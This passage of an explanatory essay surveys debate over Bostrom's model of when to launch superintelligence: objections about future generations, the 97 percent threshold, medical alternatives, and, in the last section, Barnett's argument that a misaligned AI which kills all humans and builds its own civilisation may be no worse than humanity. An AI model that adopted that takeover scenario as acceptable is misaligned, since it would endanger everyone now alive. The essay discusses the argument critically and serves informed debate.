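Jones points out that even when the risk is below these cutoffs, waiting may be better if the risk can fall further. Houlden added this possibility to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension* (2024) and, after correcting a coding error in 2025, found that some pauses were worthwhile.

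### Objections to counting only the living

Many readers who discussed Bostrom's paper online objected to its moral view. One compared it to advising someone who wants to stay alive and doesn't care how many others die. Another complained that the model leaves out what people actually want, including happy lives for their children, the survival of humanity and a world they can understand.

Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible moral view, so it is worth knowing what it implies. He said he wasn't endorsing it as the whole of morality. He also pointed out that people love their parents as well as their children, and concern for parents favours an earlier launch. He accepted that humanity's survival matters to people, but thought it belonged in a separate analysis.

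Giving even a little weight to future generations changes the results considerably. One critic modified the model so that people give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If launching now carries a 50 percent risk and safety work reduces that risk by 5 percent a year, this change lengthens the recommended delay from about 9 to 22 years and cuts the risk at launch from 32 to 16 percent. People who care mostly about those now alive, but somewhat about the future, might therefore want to wait more than twice as long as the original model recommends.

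Another objection uses the 97 percent threshold. A plan that killed 97 percent of people for certain, so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, would give the same average life expectancy as a launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Almost everyone would reject that plan, yet the launch seems worse in one respect, because it would probably leave no survivors to continue humanity.

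Bostrom answered that the threshold concerns life expectancy and was not meant to show which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that the lottery would leave survivors and victims with extremely unequal lives. These replies explain why someone might reject the lottery, but they also imply that average life expectancy can't settle whether to launch, even for people who care only about those now alive.

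Some critics thought the models were too optimistic about life after a launch that didn't kill everyone. A few people might control the superintelligence and keep its benefits for themselves, or use it to make others' lives worse than death. Bostrom's quality-of-life adjustment could represent some of this, but he gives life after a successful launch a positive value in every case. Someone who thinks permanent oppression is likely should accept less risk than his tables suggest.

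### Could medicine advance without superintelligence?

Bostrom's main comparison assumes that people will keep dying at the present rate unless someone launches a superintelligence. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject this as a false dichotomy. They think researchers can develop gene therapies, cancer vaccines and other treatments without superintelligence, with help from AI built for narrow medical purposes. They also recommend preserving the brains of people who die, in the hope that later medicine could revive them.

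Even moderate medical progress would make waiting more attractive. If it doubled remaining life expectancy from 40 to 80 years, the best delay in Bostrom's basic model would rise from about 9 to 19 years, assuming a launch risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching would fall only from 97 to 94 percent, so that threshold is a poor guide to the best launch date.

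Bostrom tests the effect of a medical breakthrough, but critics complained that he never estimates how likely one is. In the discussion, he agreed that better longevity medicine or brain preservation would justify a longer delay, but noted that longevity research has advanced slowly and that hardly anyone has chosen brain preservation. AI short of superintelligence might speed up medicine, which he saw as another reason to pause late rather than early.

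Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a hurried launch would kill the same sick people it was meant to save. That follows only if the launch is almost certain to go wrong. Their other arguments don't require the risk to be that high, but they depend on how soon new treatments would arrive and whether anyone could revive a preserved brain, which are both unclear. A person with a year to live may still have a better chance of surviving with an early launch, although it would put everyone else at risk too.

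### Does the usual case for delay rest on utilitarianism?

Matthew Barnett, who warned in 2023 that a pause might never end, has also questioned the moral case for one. Advocates of a pause often rely on the argument in "Astronomical Waste". Barnett thinks the argument applies to an asteroid that would end all civilisation but not to a misaligned AI, which could kill every human and then build a civilisation of its own. If the members of that civilisation were conscious and lived well, an impartial utilitarian would have no obvious reason to prefer humans to them.

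Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay depends on an unstated preference for the human species. Without that preference, he thinks, the main question is whether people now alive benefit, and those who put the risk of extinction below about 15 percent have good reason to favour speed. Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk gives him some support, because it refers to the destruction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", and an AI civilisation could count as continuing that life.

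Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could still support delay by arguing that AIs wouldn't be conscious or would create less value than humans, but he complains that advocates seldom make this argument in detail. One critic replied that humans care about many things besides pleasant experiences, and that a misaligned AI probably wouldn't care about the same things. Barnett answered that humans disagree about values too, and that without evidence about AI civilisations, there is no reason to assume they would be worse.

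If nobody knows whether an AI civilisation would be wonderful or worthless, even an impartial utilitarian may want time to find out before allowing one to replace humanity. People can also oppose human extinction for non-utilitarian reasons, such as a right not to be killed or a wish for their children to have descendants. Barnett's argument challenges the case for delay based on the total value of the future, but it gives no reason to think that delay makes human extinction more likely.
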